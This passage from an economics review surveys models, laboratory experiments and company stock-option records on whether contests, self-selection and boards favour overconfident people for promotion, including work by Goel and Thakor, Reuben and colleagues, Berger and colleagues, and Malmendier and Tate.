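Bastani and colleagues prove that the overconfident worker works harder, wins promotion more often and earns more at either level of the firm. But if he wins, his expected ability is lower than his colleague's would be if she won, because his extra practice lets him win with slightly less ability. In an example where practice builds skill quickly, his effort is 0.324 and hers is 0.308. He wins 53.2% of the time but thinks his chance is 69.8%. His expected ability after promotion is 0.656, compared with 0.677 for her.

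Goel and Thakor's contest also produces overconfident winners with less ability, but for a different reason and with worse consequences for the firm. Their overconfident managers owe more of their results to luck, which will not help them in the new job. In Bastani and colleagues' model, the overconfident worker is the more productive of the two workers after promotion, at 1.305 against 1.294, because he keeps the skill he has built up. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to measure how well newly promoted managers do the job as well as test their ability.

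In the example above, the overconfident worker's effort is about a third more burdensome to him than hers is to her, but higher wages and better odds of promotion leave him better off than if he had no bias. When practice builds skill more slowly, the same bias raises his chance of promotion to only 51.1% and leaves him slightly worse off.

His colleague's chance of promotion falls from 50% to 46.8% in the example with fast learning, and she has less reason to try, because the same effort is less likely to win. Other employers offer her slightly higher wages whether she wins or loses, because they are more impressed by a win against a hard-working rival and think less badly of a loss to one, but overall she is still marginally worse off. These effects are small and come from parameters that Bastani and colleagues picked for illustration. They also depend on ability multiplying the effect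 of effort. If ability and effort can instead substitute for each other, both workers try equally hard and the overconfident one has no advantage.

### Claiming what others leave

Overconfidence can also pay off by making people compete for things that stronger rivals leave alone. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, modeled two individuals who each decide whether to claim a resource worth *r*. If only one claims it, he gets it for nothing. If both do, they fight, each pays a cost *c*, and the stronger one takes the resource. An individual's expected gain is

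*p*(wins a fight) · (*r* − *c*) − *p*(loses a fight) · *c* + *p*(claims unopposed) · *r*.

Individuals claim the resource when they think they are stronger than their rival. They judge their rival's strength with some error, and overconfident individuals also overestimate their own. These errors sometimes lead the stronger individual to give way, so a weaker but more confident one gets the resource. If there were no errors about rivals, unbiased individuals would never fight, because the weaker one would always give way.

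Someone who would lose any fight still gains on average by claiming a resource if the chance that his rival stays away is greater than *c*/(*r* + *c*), where *r* is the value of the resource and *c* is the cost of a fight. This threshold is one quarter when the resource is worth three times the cost of a fight, and two thirds when it is worth half the cost.

Johnson and Fowler then let the more successful types spread through a population. In their simplest version, individuals are equally likely to overestimate or underestimate a rival by a fixed amount. If *r*/*c* is greater than 1.5, the only stable population consists entirely of overconfident individuals. Between one third and 1.5, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals can last, and so can an unbiased population if errors are small. Below one third, a population of underconfident individuals is always stable. When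 errors follow a bell curve instead, overconfidence wins above a single threshold of about 0.7 and underconfidence wins below it, so an unbiased population is stable only exactly at the threshold. The threshold falls to 0.45 if a fight harms the winner only a fifth as much as the loser. The most successful bias grows with the size of the errors.

Applying for a senior post probably meets this condition easily, since the job is valuable and a failed application does the applicant little harm. But nobody in Johnson and Fowler's model judges the contestants' records. Overconfident individuals gain because others do not come forward, so the model supports self-selection more than selection by contest. A firm that automatically considered every eligible manager would remove the overconfident candidates' advantage.

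Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, found a similar advantage in a simulation of war. They placed 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces and let each state attack its weakest neighbor whenever it estimated its chance of winning at more than 50%. At the start, some states overestimated their own resources and others underestimated them, but the typical state was unbiased. Overconfident states came to dominate. In one run with a typical pattern, the survivors overestimated their resources about fourfold, though extremely overconfident states did badly.

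Johnson and colleagues call one reason for this the lottery effect. Overconfident states fight more wars. Many of these states are destroyed, but a few win several wars in a row and gain territory that helps them win the next. Overconfident states attack only when they believe they will probably win, so they are not gamblers in the ordinary sense.

The result also depended on the odds that states required before attacking. When Johnson and colleagues made states wait for much better than even odds, overconfidence became more successful still, because unbiased states passed up wars they would probably have won. When the rule allowed attacks at worse than even odds, underconfident states did better. Overconfidence can correct for an overly cautious rule, which is also one reason a company might want an overconfident chief executive.

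### When a firm wants an overconfident person

A chief executive may be more cautious than shareholders would like, because his salary, reputation and savings all depend on one company, while shareholders can spread their money over many. Goel and Thakor find that moderate overprecision offsets this caution, but too much destroys value.

Suppose that a chief executive subtracts a charge for risk from a project's expected profit, and that the charge rises with the square of the spread he perceives. For a project with an expected profit of $3 million, he would charge $4 million for the risk but the shareholders would charge only $1 million, so he refuses a project that they would like. If he underestimated the spread by a factor of 1.5, he would charge $1.8 million and accept. At a factor of 2, his charge would equal theirs. At a factor of 3, he would charge only $0.4 million and would accept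 an equally risky project with an expected profit of $0.5 million, which the shareholders would want him to refuse.

Goel and Thakor also find that overconfident chief executives gather too little information before investing, and that a board acting for shareholders will dismiss those who are much too confident or much too diffident. A board might therefore look for some overconfidence when it hires, but it should not simply choose the most overconfident candidate.

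Espitia gives a reason for firms to hire overconfident employees deliberately that does not depend on dislike of risk. An employee receives private information about a situation and acts on it for the firm. The firm's ideal action is θ and the employee's is *y*(θ), which may differ from θ. Candidates agree on how common each situation is and how often each piece of information turns up. They differ only in how much they read into the information, and the overprecise ones read too much into it.

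With two possible situations, one calling for a low action θ₁ and the other for a high action θ₂, the firm prefers an overprecise employee if and only if

θ₂ − θ₁ > *y*(θ₂) − *y*(θ₁).

The firm prefers an overconfident employee when a calibrated employee would change their action too little from one situation to the other. If a calibrated employee would change it too much, the firm prefers someone underconfident, who reads too little into the information. If the firm and the employee want the same change, the firm prefers a calibrated employee.

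Suppose, for example, that a manager dislikes giving low rewards. The chief executive wants to pay a bonus of $10,000 for good work and nothing for poor work, while the manager would like to pay $10,000 and $4,000. Good and poor work are equally common, and the manager's impression of a subordinate is right 75% of the time. A calibrated manager pays $8,500 after a good impression and $5,500 after a bad one. With the same information, the chief executive would pay $7,500 and $2,500, so the manager overpays by $1,000 after a good impression and $3,000 after a bad one.

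A manager who thinks that his impressions are right 92% of the time pays $9,500 and $4,500, which is $2,000 too much in both cases. The average overpayment is the same as with errors of $1,000 and $3,000, but the firm loses less because, in Espitia's model, its loss grows with the square of each error. To reduce the average overpayment, the firm needs another tool, such as paying the manager to act differently.

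Other posts call for underconfidence. Espitia describes a risk manager at a nuclear power plant who agrees with the director about what to do when danger is high, but wants to relax precautions too far when it is low. The director would prefer an underconfident risk manager, who would react less to a reassuring reading. If the best employee for a post would pay very little attention to his own information, the director may do better to make the decision herself.

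### Telling deliberate hiring from accidental selection

Company records could show whether boards want overconfident leaders or merely end up with them. The main test compares two candidates with equal results, since only a board that wants overconfidence should favor the more overconfident one. But a board may see qualities that a researcher does not. Overconfident candidates might work longer hours or interview more persuasively, and a board that chose them for those qualities would seem to be choosing them for their overconfidence.

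Changes in what boards know about candidates could also help show whether they select overconfident leaders by accident or on purpose. Accidental selection should weaken when a board starts to examine how risky each candidate's projects were, because it happens only when the board doesn't know this. Better information should make deliberate hiring easier, since a board has to recognize overconfidence to hire for it.

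Comparing different posts would also help show whether firms select overprecise people deliberately or by accident. If firms hire as Espitia describes, they should choose overprecise people for jobs in which employees tend to respond too little to information, and avoid them for jobs like the one at the nuclear plant. In a contest for the best result, the job matters less than how many people compete for it and how freely they can choose their risks. If a bank chose its heads of trading and risk control from the same pool of successful traders, and both appointees were usually overprecise, accident would be the more likely explanation, since few banks would want an overprecise head of risk control.

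The degree of overconfidence also helps show whether a board is selecting for it. In Goel and Thakor's model, the board wants only moderate overconfidence, but a simple contest for the best result favors even extreme overconfidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 managers, the overconfident managers' results varied 1.5 times as much as those of their calibrated colleagues, and they cleared the 5% bar 14% of the time. A manager whose results varied three times as much as the calibrated managers' would clear it 29% of the time. If extremely overprecise people win most often, the board is probably not choosing them for their overconfidence.

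The reverse finding, that moderately overconfident people win most often, would be harder to interpret. Boards might be seeking them out, but Santos-Pinto's effort contest produces the same pattern even though nobody in it wants an overconfident winner. Moderately overconfident workers win in his model because they produce more, so their advantage should disappear among candidates with equal output. If it didn't, that would be better evidence that boards seek out overconfidence.

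## Laboratory experiments on who competes, who is chosen and how they perform

In a company, the same people decide to compete, impress the board and produce the results, so researchers find it hard to tell which step brings overconfident people to the top. Laboratory experiments let them study one step at a time, starting with the decision to compete.

### Who enters the contest

In *Do Women Shy Away from Competition? Do Men Compete Too Much?* (2007), the economists Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund paid people to add up numbers, first at a fixed rate for each correct answer and then in a contest that paid only the best of four. Participants then chose one of the two payment schemes for another round. Men and women had done equally well, but 73% of the men and 35% of the women chose the contest.

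The winner earned four times the fixed rate, so the contest paid better on average only for people with more than a one in four chance of winning. Someone who outperforms 63% of the pool has about that chance of beating three opponents, because 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.25. Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales (2015), in *Overconfidence and Preferences for Competition*, put the break-even point at the top 37% of performers. (They give the share of men who entered as 53%, which is closer to the share for both sexes combined.) By this standard, about the right number of women entered and about twice the right number of men, although some of the best women may have stayed out while weaker ones entered.

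Niederle and Vesterlund attributed the gap partly to men's greater overplacement and partly to men's liking competition more. It is hard to say how much each contributes because researchers usually measure confidence by asking people to guess their rank, and a single guess is a rough measure. Adjusting for that guess removes only part of the effect of confidence, and the rest can be mistaken for a taste for competition.

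If men and women enter at these rates from an evenly divided pool, 68% of the contestants are men, so an employer who picked the winner at random would choose a man about two times in three. Sex is only a rough proxy for overconfidence, but self-selection would work the same way if the two groups were overconfident and calibrated people.

Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales repeated the experiment with the MBA students who entered the University of Chicago's business school in 2006, and then followed their careers. The students had 150 seconds to add as many sets of four two-digit numbers as they could. They earned $4 per correct answer at the fixed rate. In the contest, they earned $16 per correct answer if they beat three others and nothing otherwise. They also guessed their rank among the four, so overconfidence was measured as overplacement. The students took part in their first month at the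 school, before their new jobs could make them more confident.

Those who had chosen the contest earned about $14,600 (9%) more a year in their first jobs after graduation and were 14 percentage points more likely to go into finance or consulting. In this group, then, a liking for competition drew people into the fields with the most intense competition. Overconfidence, in the form of overplacement, predicted neither starting pay nor choice of industry.

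Reuben and colleagues compared the earnings of students who had chosen the contest with those of students who had not, seven years after graduation. Among students with average overconfidence, the two groups earned about the same. Among students one standard deviation below the average, the competitive ones earned $76,000 more than the less competitive ones. Among students one standard deviation above it, the competitive ones earned $36,000 less. Students who were both competitive and overconfident were more likely to leave finance and consulting and to have career gaps of more than six months.

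These industries often promote people or push them out, so they set a low bar that penalizes risky or weak performers. The result counts against the idea that overconfidence builds up steadily with each promotion, since some overconfident people seem to drop out along the way. However, average pay is a poor guide to who reaches the very top, where more variable results could still favor overconfident people.

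People who want to lead tend to think they lead well. Alzahawi, Reit and Flynn (2024), in *A legend in one's own mind*, studied 472 executives on a leadership course, using 3,830 ratings from the executives and their managers, peers and subordinates. More ambitious executives rated themselves as more effective (a regression coefficient of 0.13), but other people's ratings hardly rose with ambition (0.02). Only subordinates' ratings showed a slight link. The study is limited because the executives had already reached senior posts and colleagues' ratings are not an objective test of skill. Still, a company that waits for volunteers will probably attract people who rate their own leadership more highly than their colleagues do.

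### Rankings and risk

People's position in a contest can change how much risk they take. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, ran investment experiments with finance professionals and students. Professionals who were behind took more risk when they were ranked, even when their rank did not affect their pay. Students took more risk only when pay depended on rank.

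This supports one part of the theory, that contests change how much risk people take. But it fits Hvide and Kristiansen's weak candidates, who gamble knowing the odds, at least as well as it fits Goel and Thakor's overconfident managers. The difference between professionals and students also matters for employers, because if professionals care about rank for its own sake, weaker traders might still gamble at a bank that stopped paying bonuses by rank but kept publishing a league table.

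### Choosing a representative

Many organizations choose leaders without directly comparing the candidates' results. A committee may listen to candidates describe themselves and pick the one who seems best. This selection by impression can favor overconfident people even if they take no more risk than others. Selection by results, as in Goel and Thakor's model, depends on what people produce.

Reuben, Rey-Biel and colleagues (2011) studied the first kind in *The Emergence of Male Leadership in Competitive Environments*. They brought back 134 of the Chicago MBA students 15 months after the adding task and asked them to recall how many sums they had solved at the fixed rate. A student whose answer was within one of the true number could earn $50. The students had learned their scores at the end of the original study, but on average men remembered solving 2.3 more sums than they had (31% too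 many) and women 0.9 more (14%). Men and women were about equally likely to overestimate, but the men who did so overestimated by more. Huffman and colleagues found that store managers also remembered their past performance as better than it was.

The students then met in groups of up to four. Each student said how well they expected to do, and the group had five minutes to choose a representative to compete against the representatives of four other groups. If the representative won, every member earned $4 for each sum he or she had solved, so everyone had a reason to choose the best person. In some groups the representative also received a fee of $20 or $75, win or lose, which gave members a reason to exaggerate.

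The students exaggerated only a little. With no fee, they claimed 0.08 more sums than they remembered, and with the $75 fee they claimed 0.93 more. Across all students, honest memory errors came to about 2 sums and exaggeration to about half a sum. Catching liars would therefore have helped the groups little, because most of the error was in what people sincerely believed.

The students whom the groups chose as representatives remembered solving 14.4 sums on average but had actually solved 10.7. This overestimate of 3.7 sums was nearly twice the average for all students. In the new competition, the representatives solved 10.9 sums on average. Their actual past scores predicted this performance far better than their remembered scores did, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.51 respectively.

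Groups that take their members at their word will pick people with flattering memories, even if they don't particularly like confidence. Suppose three members each solved 10 sums but remember solving 9, 11 and 14. If the group picks the member who reports the highest number, it picks the one who overestimates the most. A board has the same problem when it picks the manager with the best result and gets one who was unusually lucky, except that in the group's case the error is in the candidate's beliefs.

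Reuben and colleagues used the experiment mainly to explain why groups chose so few women. Women made up 13.8% of the representatives, but would have made up 20.7% if the groups had gone by true past scores. Across the 29 groups, that is 4 women instead of 6, which is too few to tell much about the size of the gap. The evidence that groups favored people who remembered their past scores as better than they were is firmer, because it draws on all the representatives, including men.

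This experiment comes close to the ideal of measuring overconfidence before anyone is chosen, and in losers as well as winners. Self-selection cannot explain the selection effect, since every group member was available to be chosen, and success in the contest could not have caused it. However, the error was overestimation, and participants could not choose how much risk to take. The loss in performance was also modest. Reuben and colleagues estimated that a group free of these errors would score about half a sum more in the competition, or roughly 5% of a representative's score.

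### Making a good impression

In the Chicago experiment, a confident person gained by naming a higher number. Confident people may also gain from how they speak and behave. Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues (2019) tested this in five studies in *Playing the trump card*. In the first, human-resources consultants in a real hiring process assessed candidates for an advertised leadership job and gave better recommendations to the overconfident ones.

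In the second study, participants gave a five-minute job talk to a panel of experts. The overconfident ones were less affected by the stress of being judged and so gave better talks. Ronay and colleagues argue that this advantage is hard to fake, because a candidate who bluffs may show signs of bluffing, while one who sincerely overestimates herself gives the same signals as someone whose confidence is justified.

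The other studies looked at whether evidence of competence corrects the error. Ronay and colleagues varied how competent a candidate appeared and found that, at every level, people saw more leadership potential in confident candidates. In the 2016 American primaries, confidence swayed voters whether or not they thought the candidate was competent. In a computer simulation, competent candidates became less likely to win once candidates adapted to voters' preference for confidence.

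The first study used real candidates, but the overconfident ones may have differed in other ways that the consultants liked, such as being more outgoing. The experiment that varied competence deals with this problem better, but it tested reactions to confidence, and a candidate who is preferred to a hesitant one of equal ability isn't necessarily overconfident. Together, the studies make it likely that judges reward confidence, and that overconfident people benefit because judges cannot easily distinguish overconfidence from justified confidence.

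Earlier studies of pairs and groups working on tasks also found that overconfident members gained more status because their peers thought them more competent. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013), in *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, tested whether this advantage lasts once group members learn how good these people really are. The groups still viewed the overconfident members positively. An organization therefore can't count on colleagues to correct its selection mistakes, although a missed sales target that costs everyone a bonus may provoke a harsher reaction than a wrong answer in a laboratory.

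Overconfident people may also pursue status differently. In four further studies, they were keener on high positions and more inclined to seek them through dominance (asserting themselves over others) than through prestige (earning respect). The last study, of real supervisors and their subordinates, looked at how far people were expected to rise, rather than whether they were promoted, and linked this to overconfidence through dominance.

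If a board prefers the more overconfident of two candidates with equal results, it may have mistaken overconfidence for ability. A researcher could check this by showing some boards how each candidate's past predictions compared with what happened. A board that had been misled should then lose its preference, while one that wanted overconfidence should keep it.

The impressions overconfident people make and the results of the risks they take also favor them under different conditions. Taking extra risk doesn't help against a single equally good rival, but a confident manner could win over a panel interviewing only two people. If companies with two finalists for a post chose the overconfident one as often as companies with ten, impressions would be the better explanation.

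### Managers who want the job

The experiments so far show who comes forward and who gets chosen. In *How Do You Find a Good Manager?*, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do once they are in charge. At a laboratory in Essex, 555 participants worked in 728 teams, each with one manager and two workers. In 20 sessions, the job of manager went to those who said they wanted it most, on a scale of 1 to 10, and in 19 others it was assigned by lot.

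The teams solved numerical, spatial and verbal problems, and a team's score was the lowest of its three scores. The manager assigned workers to problem types, could reassign them at any time, and had to ask them about their progress. Managers' bonuses depended on the team's score, but managers and workers earned the same on average, so people had little financial reason to want the manager's job unless they liked less certain pay.

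Managers kept their role through four rounds, each with a different, randomly assigned team, so Weidmann and colleagues could estimate what a manager added beyond the team members' skills. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised a team's score by 0.23 standard deviations, nearly as much as a similar improvement in the two workers' combined skills.

Teams whose managers had wanted the job scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than teams with managers chosen by lot, and about 0.10 lower after adjustments for the team's skills and other differences. The first figure has a *p*-value of 0.09, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eleven if the two methods were equally good. This probably overstates the evidence, because Weidmann and colleagues treated the 728 teams as independent in their calculation, even though they assigned whole sessions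 to one method or the other and each manager led up to four teams. The results suggest that selecting people who wanted the job did not produce better managers and may have produced worse ones.

The role of overconfidence is even less certain. In an exploratory analysis, Weidmann and colleagues asked participants how they compared with their peers, and counted them as overconfident if they rated themselves higher than their contribution to their teams would justify. People who wanted to be in charge were 0.41 standard deviations more overconfident. But a contribution estimated from four short rounds is noisy, so someone who was good, knew it and was unlucky with her teams would count as overconfident.

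Weidmann and colleagues also tested how well participants could read emotions from photographs of eyes, and this evidence does not depend on these estimates. Among managers who had wanted the job, those who rated their people skills higher tended to score lower on the test (a correlation of −0.37) and to get less out of their teams. Among managers chosen by lot, there was no significant correlation between self-rated people skills and test scores. Overestimating one's social skills could plausibly do harm in a job that consists largely of talking to people, but these results don't prove that it did. People who wanted to manage were also more outgoing and more willing to take risks.

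Weidmann and colleagues also used the managers chosen by lot to simulate promotion by results. They simulated appointing the top third by individual score on the problems, much as a firm promotes its best salesman to sales manager. This worked less well than choosing the people who had done best in a game about assigning imaginary workers to tasks. Selection by this game improved the quality of managers by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations compared with choosing the most eager. A firm can therefore lose out by promoting its best performers, even if none of them took unusual risks, because the new job calls for different skills.

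### A lottery among the best candidates

Managers drawn by lot did at least as well as eager ones in that experiment, but a lottery does not select for ability. Some institutions have combined a lottery with selection on ability. In the 18th century, the University of Basel drew up a list of three candidates for a professorship and chose among them by lot, mainly to stop powerful families from controlling appointments. In *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, Berger, Osterloh and colleagues tested this method in 2020 as a remedy for overconfident leadership.

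In one experiment, 864 students in groups of six took a timed quiz of 30 general-knowledge questions. In a third of the groups the best scorer became leader, in another third the leader was drawn by lottery from all six members, and in the rest by lottery from the three best scorers. The leader then chose one of four ways to divide money between herself and the other five. An equal division gave everyone 210 units. The most selfish one gave the leader 370 and the others 10 each, so compared with the equal division she gained about $18 and the others together lost about $110. The other two options were in between, one nearly equal and one moderately selfish.

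Berger and colleagues defined hubris as the abuse of power by overconfident people. They counted a leader as showing hubris if she overestimated her own quiz score and chose one of the two selfish divisions. Among overconfident leaders, 39% chose a selfish division when the best scorer led, compared with 12% when a lottery picked the leader from the top three scorers.

| How the group got its leader | Leaders' average score (out of 30) | Selfish choices by leaders who overestimated their score | Selfish choices by other leaders | Selfish choices by all leaders |
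|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 15.5 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lottery among the best three | 12.1 | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
| Lottery among all six | 11.8 | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

The last column is much less encouraging, because leaders as a whole behaved about equally selfishly under all three methods. The lottery among the best three made overconfident leaders less selfish, but the other leaders were more selfish under it, and the two differences almost cancel out. Berger and colleagues report the behavior of these other leaders but leave it to later research, because under their definition only overconfident people can show hubris. But for the people who received 10 units each, it would hardly have mattered whether their leader had overestimated her quiz score.

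Berger and colleagues explain their main result by arguing that winning a contest confirms an overconfident person's belief that she is exceptional, whereas winning a lottery reminds her that she was lucky. If so, a lottery among all six should humble people even more than one among the best three. But 35% of the overconfident leaders chosen by lottery from all six were selfish, nearly as many as after the contest. Only 17 overconfident leaders were chosen this way, so the result could be chance.

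Leaders who won on merit might also have felt they deserved more. To check this, Berger and colleagues asked another 168 people what division would be appropriate, given how the leader was chosen and how well leaders had scored. Only 7% of those asked about leaders chosen by contest thought a selfish division was appropriate, so the overconfident winners took more than most people thought fair.

The lottery among the best three did reduce leaders' competence. Its leaders answered 3.4 fewer questions correctly than leaders chosen by score alone, and their lead over the rest of their group was about half as large. A loss like this is expected in a group of six, where the third-best person is only slightly better than average. If scores follow a bell curve, a draw among the best three of six keeps 56% of the advantage of choosing the best. With 20 candidates it keeps 79%, and with 100 it keeps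 88%. A large company with a strong list of finalists would therefore lose less competence than these groups did.

The leaders in this experiment only divided the money, so it is unclear how much the lost competence would matter. Berger and colleagues could not weigh the harm from worse decisions against the benefit of less selfish ones. They also point out that contests may put too many overconfident people into powerful posts, which their experiment could not test.

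The contest produced more overconfident leaders. Of the 48 best scorers, 28 overestimated their scores, compared with 17 of the 48 leaders drawn from all six members. But participants estimated their scores after learning whether they had become leader. Someone who learns that she beat five others has good reason to raise her estimate, and may raise it too far. The difference may therefore have arisen because success made people overconfident. Moore and Healy's account of how people estimate their scores would predict the opposite if the winners hadn't known they had won, since people who do unusually well tend to underestimate how well they did.

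A lottery among finalists should also weaken selection by results, because the top result depends most on extreme luck. Suppose 5 of 20 managers are overconfident, and their results have the same average as everyone else's but a spread of 1.5 instead of 1. An overconfident manager wins 49% of the time if the firm promotes whoever has the best result, but about 36% of the time if it draws lots among the best three. Since overconfident managers make up 25% of the pool, the lottery would remove roughly half of their excess share of promotions. It would not address managers who became overconfident because they had succeeded.

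### What would test Goel and Thakor's mechanism

None of these experiments tests Goel and Thakor's mechanism directly, because none combines a free choice of risk with a judge who promotes the person with the best result. Berger and colleagues selected leaders by their results on a quiz, but participants could not choose how much risk to take. The Chicago groups and the judges in Ronay and colleagues' study selected people by what they said and how they came across. Kirchler and colleagues let people choose their risk, but studied how ranking changes that choice, not whether overprecise people win more often. Most of the experiments also measured overestimation or overplacement rather than overprecision, which is the bias in the model.

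A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could first ask participants questions like those in the contest, have them give ranges they were 90% sure contained the answers, and compare the ranges with the correct answers. Participants would then pick projects without knowing exactly how risky each one was, and the person with the best result would win a post. If a quarter of the contestants were overprecise and took 50% more risk than the rest, they should win 49% of contests with 20 people. To have a roughly four in five chance of detecting a difference that large, researchers would need about 30 such contests, with 600 people in all, which is fewer than Berger and colleagues recruited.

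Overprecision should be easy to find. If the errors in Moore and Healy's quiz experiment followed a bell curve, participants underestimated the spread by a factor of about 1.5, the same factor as in the example. But a contest can favor overprecise people only if some contestants are more overprecise than others. An experiment on such contests would therefore have to measure how much people differ in overprecision, and whether those with the narrowest ranges choose the riskiest projects.

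Two changes to the design would help rule out other explanations. In contests between only two people, overprecise contestants should win no more than half the time. In larger contests, they should win less often if the judge can see each project's risk and is paid for choosing the ablest person. If they still won as often, something other than hidden risk would have to explain their success.

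## Company records of who is promoted to chief executive

Large American companies have to disclose what their top executives do with their stock options. In 2005 the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate proposed using these records to infer executives' beliefs, classifying executives as overconfident if they keep options they would be better off exercising. Much of the research on who becomes chief executive uses this measure or a variant of it.

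### Keeping an option too long

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy a company share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, whatever the share is worth by then. These options typically last ten years, and executives can almost always exercise them after four (Malmendier and Tate, *Behavioral CEOs*, 2015). Unlike an ordinary investor, an executive can't sell an option he no longer wants, and his contract forbids him to bet against his company's shares. His job and much of his savings depend on the same company, and to reduce that risk he has to exercise his options and sell the shares.

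Suppose an executive has options on 50,000 shares at an exercise price of $20, with a year left to run, and the shares trade at $60. If he exercises now, he makes $2 million. He also has $1 million in savings and $3 million in company shares that he must keep. Over the next year the share price is equally likely to rise by 60% or fall by 40%. Ignoring tax and interest, his wealth at the end of the year will be:

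| | Share price rises to $96 | Share price falls to $36 |
|---|---|---|
| He exercises now | $7.8 million | $4.8 million |
| He keeps the options | $9.6 million | $3.6 million |

Keeping the options pays $300,000 more on average. But with a degree of risk aversion that economists often assume (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of three), exercising would be worth as much to him as a certain $5.8 million, and keeping the options as much as a certain $4.8 million. He would keep them only if he thought the chance of a rise was at least 86%, rather than the actual 50%.

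In the main version of their measure, Malmendier and Tate class a chief executive as overconfident if he ever held options into their final year when the share price at the start of that year was at least 40% above the exercise price. They took this threshold from a model of when a rational executive would exercise his options, assuming he has the same risk aversion as in the example and two thirds of his wealth in company stock.

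The measure is meant to capture overestimation, since Malmendier and Tate define overconfidence as overrating the value one can create. Overprecision could also make an executive wait to exercise, but it would have to be severe. The man in the example would still narrowly prefer to exercise if he thought the share price varied half as much as it does, but would wait if he thought it varied a third as much. Goel and Thakor's prediction that contests favor overconfident managers rests on overprecision, so the records test a related idea about overestimation rather than the one in their model.

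### Other reasons for waiting

An executive may keep his options because he knows something good about the company that investors don't. He may mind risk less than most people. In the example, someone with a sixth of the usual risk aversion would be right to keep the options at even odds. He may have hedged by paying a bank for a contract that covers his losses if the shares fall, so waiting is not a gamble. He may want to postpone the tax due when he exercises, although this is a weak motive in the example. If he owed 40% of his gain, a year's delay would save him about $40,000 in interest at 5%, far less than the risk costs him. He may also be procrastinating, trying to impress investors, or under pressure from a board that dislikes its executives selling.

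In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2007), Malmendier and Tate argue against most of these interpretations, using data on 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Chief executives who held their stock options until expiry typically made less than they would have by exercising them earlier and diversifying, which is hard to explain by inside information. Their odds of making an acquisition in any given year were also 65% higher than those of other chief executives. When they announced one, their company's shares fell by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.12% for the others. They preferred acquisitions paid for in cash and acquisitions in unrelated businesses, and Malmendier and Tate argue that a taste for risk alone would give them no reason to prefer either. Journalists also described them as "confident" or "optimistic" more often than other chief executives.

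This is good evidence that overconfidence explains the group's average behavior, but it doesn't show why any particular executive acted as they did. The measure is also noisy. Malmendier and Tate rebuilt it for later years from two separate databases. The two versions should have been identical, and each classified around 40% of chief executives as overconfident, but their correlation was only 0.56. The share had been about 20% in the 1980–1994 data, when companies granted far fewer options and executives therefore had fewer opportunities to keep one too long. Because of these doubts, Kaplan and colleagues compared the measure with personality assessments.

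### Comparing candidates within one company

Banerjee, Dai and colleagues (2014), in *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection*, used options to test what matters most for the promotion argument, which is whether, before the board chose, future winners were already more confident than future losers. They collected 3,188 changes of chief executive between 1994 and 2011, mostly at the 1,500 companies in a broad American share index. The company promoted an insider in 1,906 of these cases, for which they compared 8,016 senior executives, about four per vacancy.

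The researchers could not use the 40% rule because few junior executives have the long history it requires. Instead, they scored every candidate by dividing the average gain per usable option by the share price, then taking the logarithm, which compresses high values. With an exercise price of $20 and a share price of $60, the gain is $40 and the ratio is 0.67. They measured the score at the end of the financial year before the change of chief executive.

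To compare candidates, they used a conditional logit model, in which the chance that the board picks candidate *j* is

*P*ⱼ = exp(β*c*ⱼ + θ*x*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β*c*ₖ + θ*x*ₖ).

Here *c* is a candidate's confidence score, *x* stands for other characteristics such as age, pay, shareholding and job title, and the sum runs over every candidate *k* in the same company. Anything the candidates share, such as the company's size or industry, cancels out. A positive β means boards tend to promote their more confident executives.

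Banerjee and colleagues found that an overconfidence score one standard deviation higher raised a candidate's chance of promotion by 4.6 percentage points, from about 25% to nearly 30%. The result held when they limited the candidates to the three or five best-paid executives, or to those who had been with the company for at least three or four years. It also held when they replaced the score with fixed cutoffs like Malmendier and Tate's.

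An advantage of this size is plausible under Goel and Thakor's model. If one of four equally able managers takes 50% more risk than the others and their results follow bell curves, he has the best result 31% of the time. This match between the model and the records is weak evidence, however, because nobody knows how much more risk a manager takes when his score is one standard deviation higher.

When Banerjee and colleagues allowed for a curved relationship between confidence and promotion, very high confidence appeared to reduce a candidate's chances. This fits the idea that boards want moderate overconfidence, or Santos-Pinto's effort contest, better than it fits a simple contest for the best result.

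The score depends partly on the share price when executives received their options, and comparing executives within the same company does not remove this problem. Suppose two executives have both kept every option they received, and the shares now trade at $60. One received hers at $30 and the other received his at $50, because he joined later. Her ratio is 0.50 and his is 0.17, although they made the same decision. Banerjee and colleagues controlled for age and, where they knew it, length of service, but two people with equal service can still have received most of their options at different prices.

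Many of the scores were also too low to suggest any mistake. The median for promoted executives was 0.151, so the shares were trading less than a fifth above the average exercise price. An average can hide one old option with an exercise price far below the share price, but at least half of the promoted executives look ordinary by this measure. The safer reading of the study is that boards favor executives who keep a larger bet on their own company, rather than irrational ones.

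An ambitious executive might keep her options as a tactic, to look committed, and sell once she had the job. Banerjee and colleagues checked for this by following executives' scores for three years after the decision. The scores fell by 0.038 for the new chief executives and by 0.036 for the executives passed over, so the winners did not suddenly sell. This doesn't rule out the tactic, because investors watch a new chief executive and selling at once would look bad. An heir apparent might also have kept her options because she expected to run the company and knew what she would do with it.

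In a separate test, companies with more confident executives were more likely to promote from within. The chance of an internal appointment rose from about 59% to 65% with a one-standard-deviation increase in confidence. This evidence is weaker because it compares different companies, and a rising share price makes everyone's options more valuable while also giving a board less reason to look outside. Banerjee and colleagues adjusted for recent share returns, but one year's return is a poor guide to the value of options granted six years earlier.

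### Boards that want confidence and boards that overlook luck

Banerjee and colleagues proposed two reasons why boards might choose overconfident people. Under the matching hypothesis, a board acts for shareholders and picks an overconfident executive because the company needs bolder investment. Under the board-failure hypothesis, directors mistake a lucky risk-taker for an able manager or indulge their own preferences. To test these hypotheses, the researchers looked at where confidence helped candidates most and at the company's value afterwards. They measured value by Tobin's Q, the market value of a company's assets divided by their book value, two and three years after the change of chief executive.

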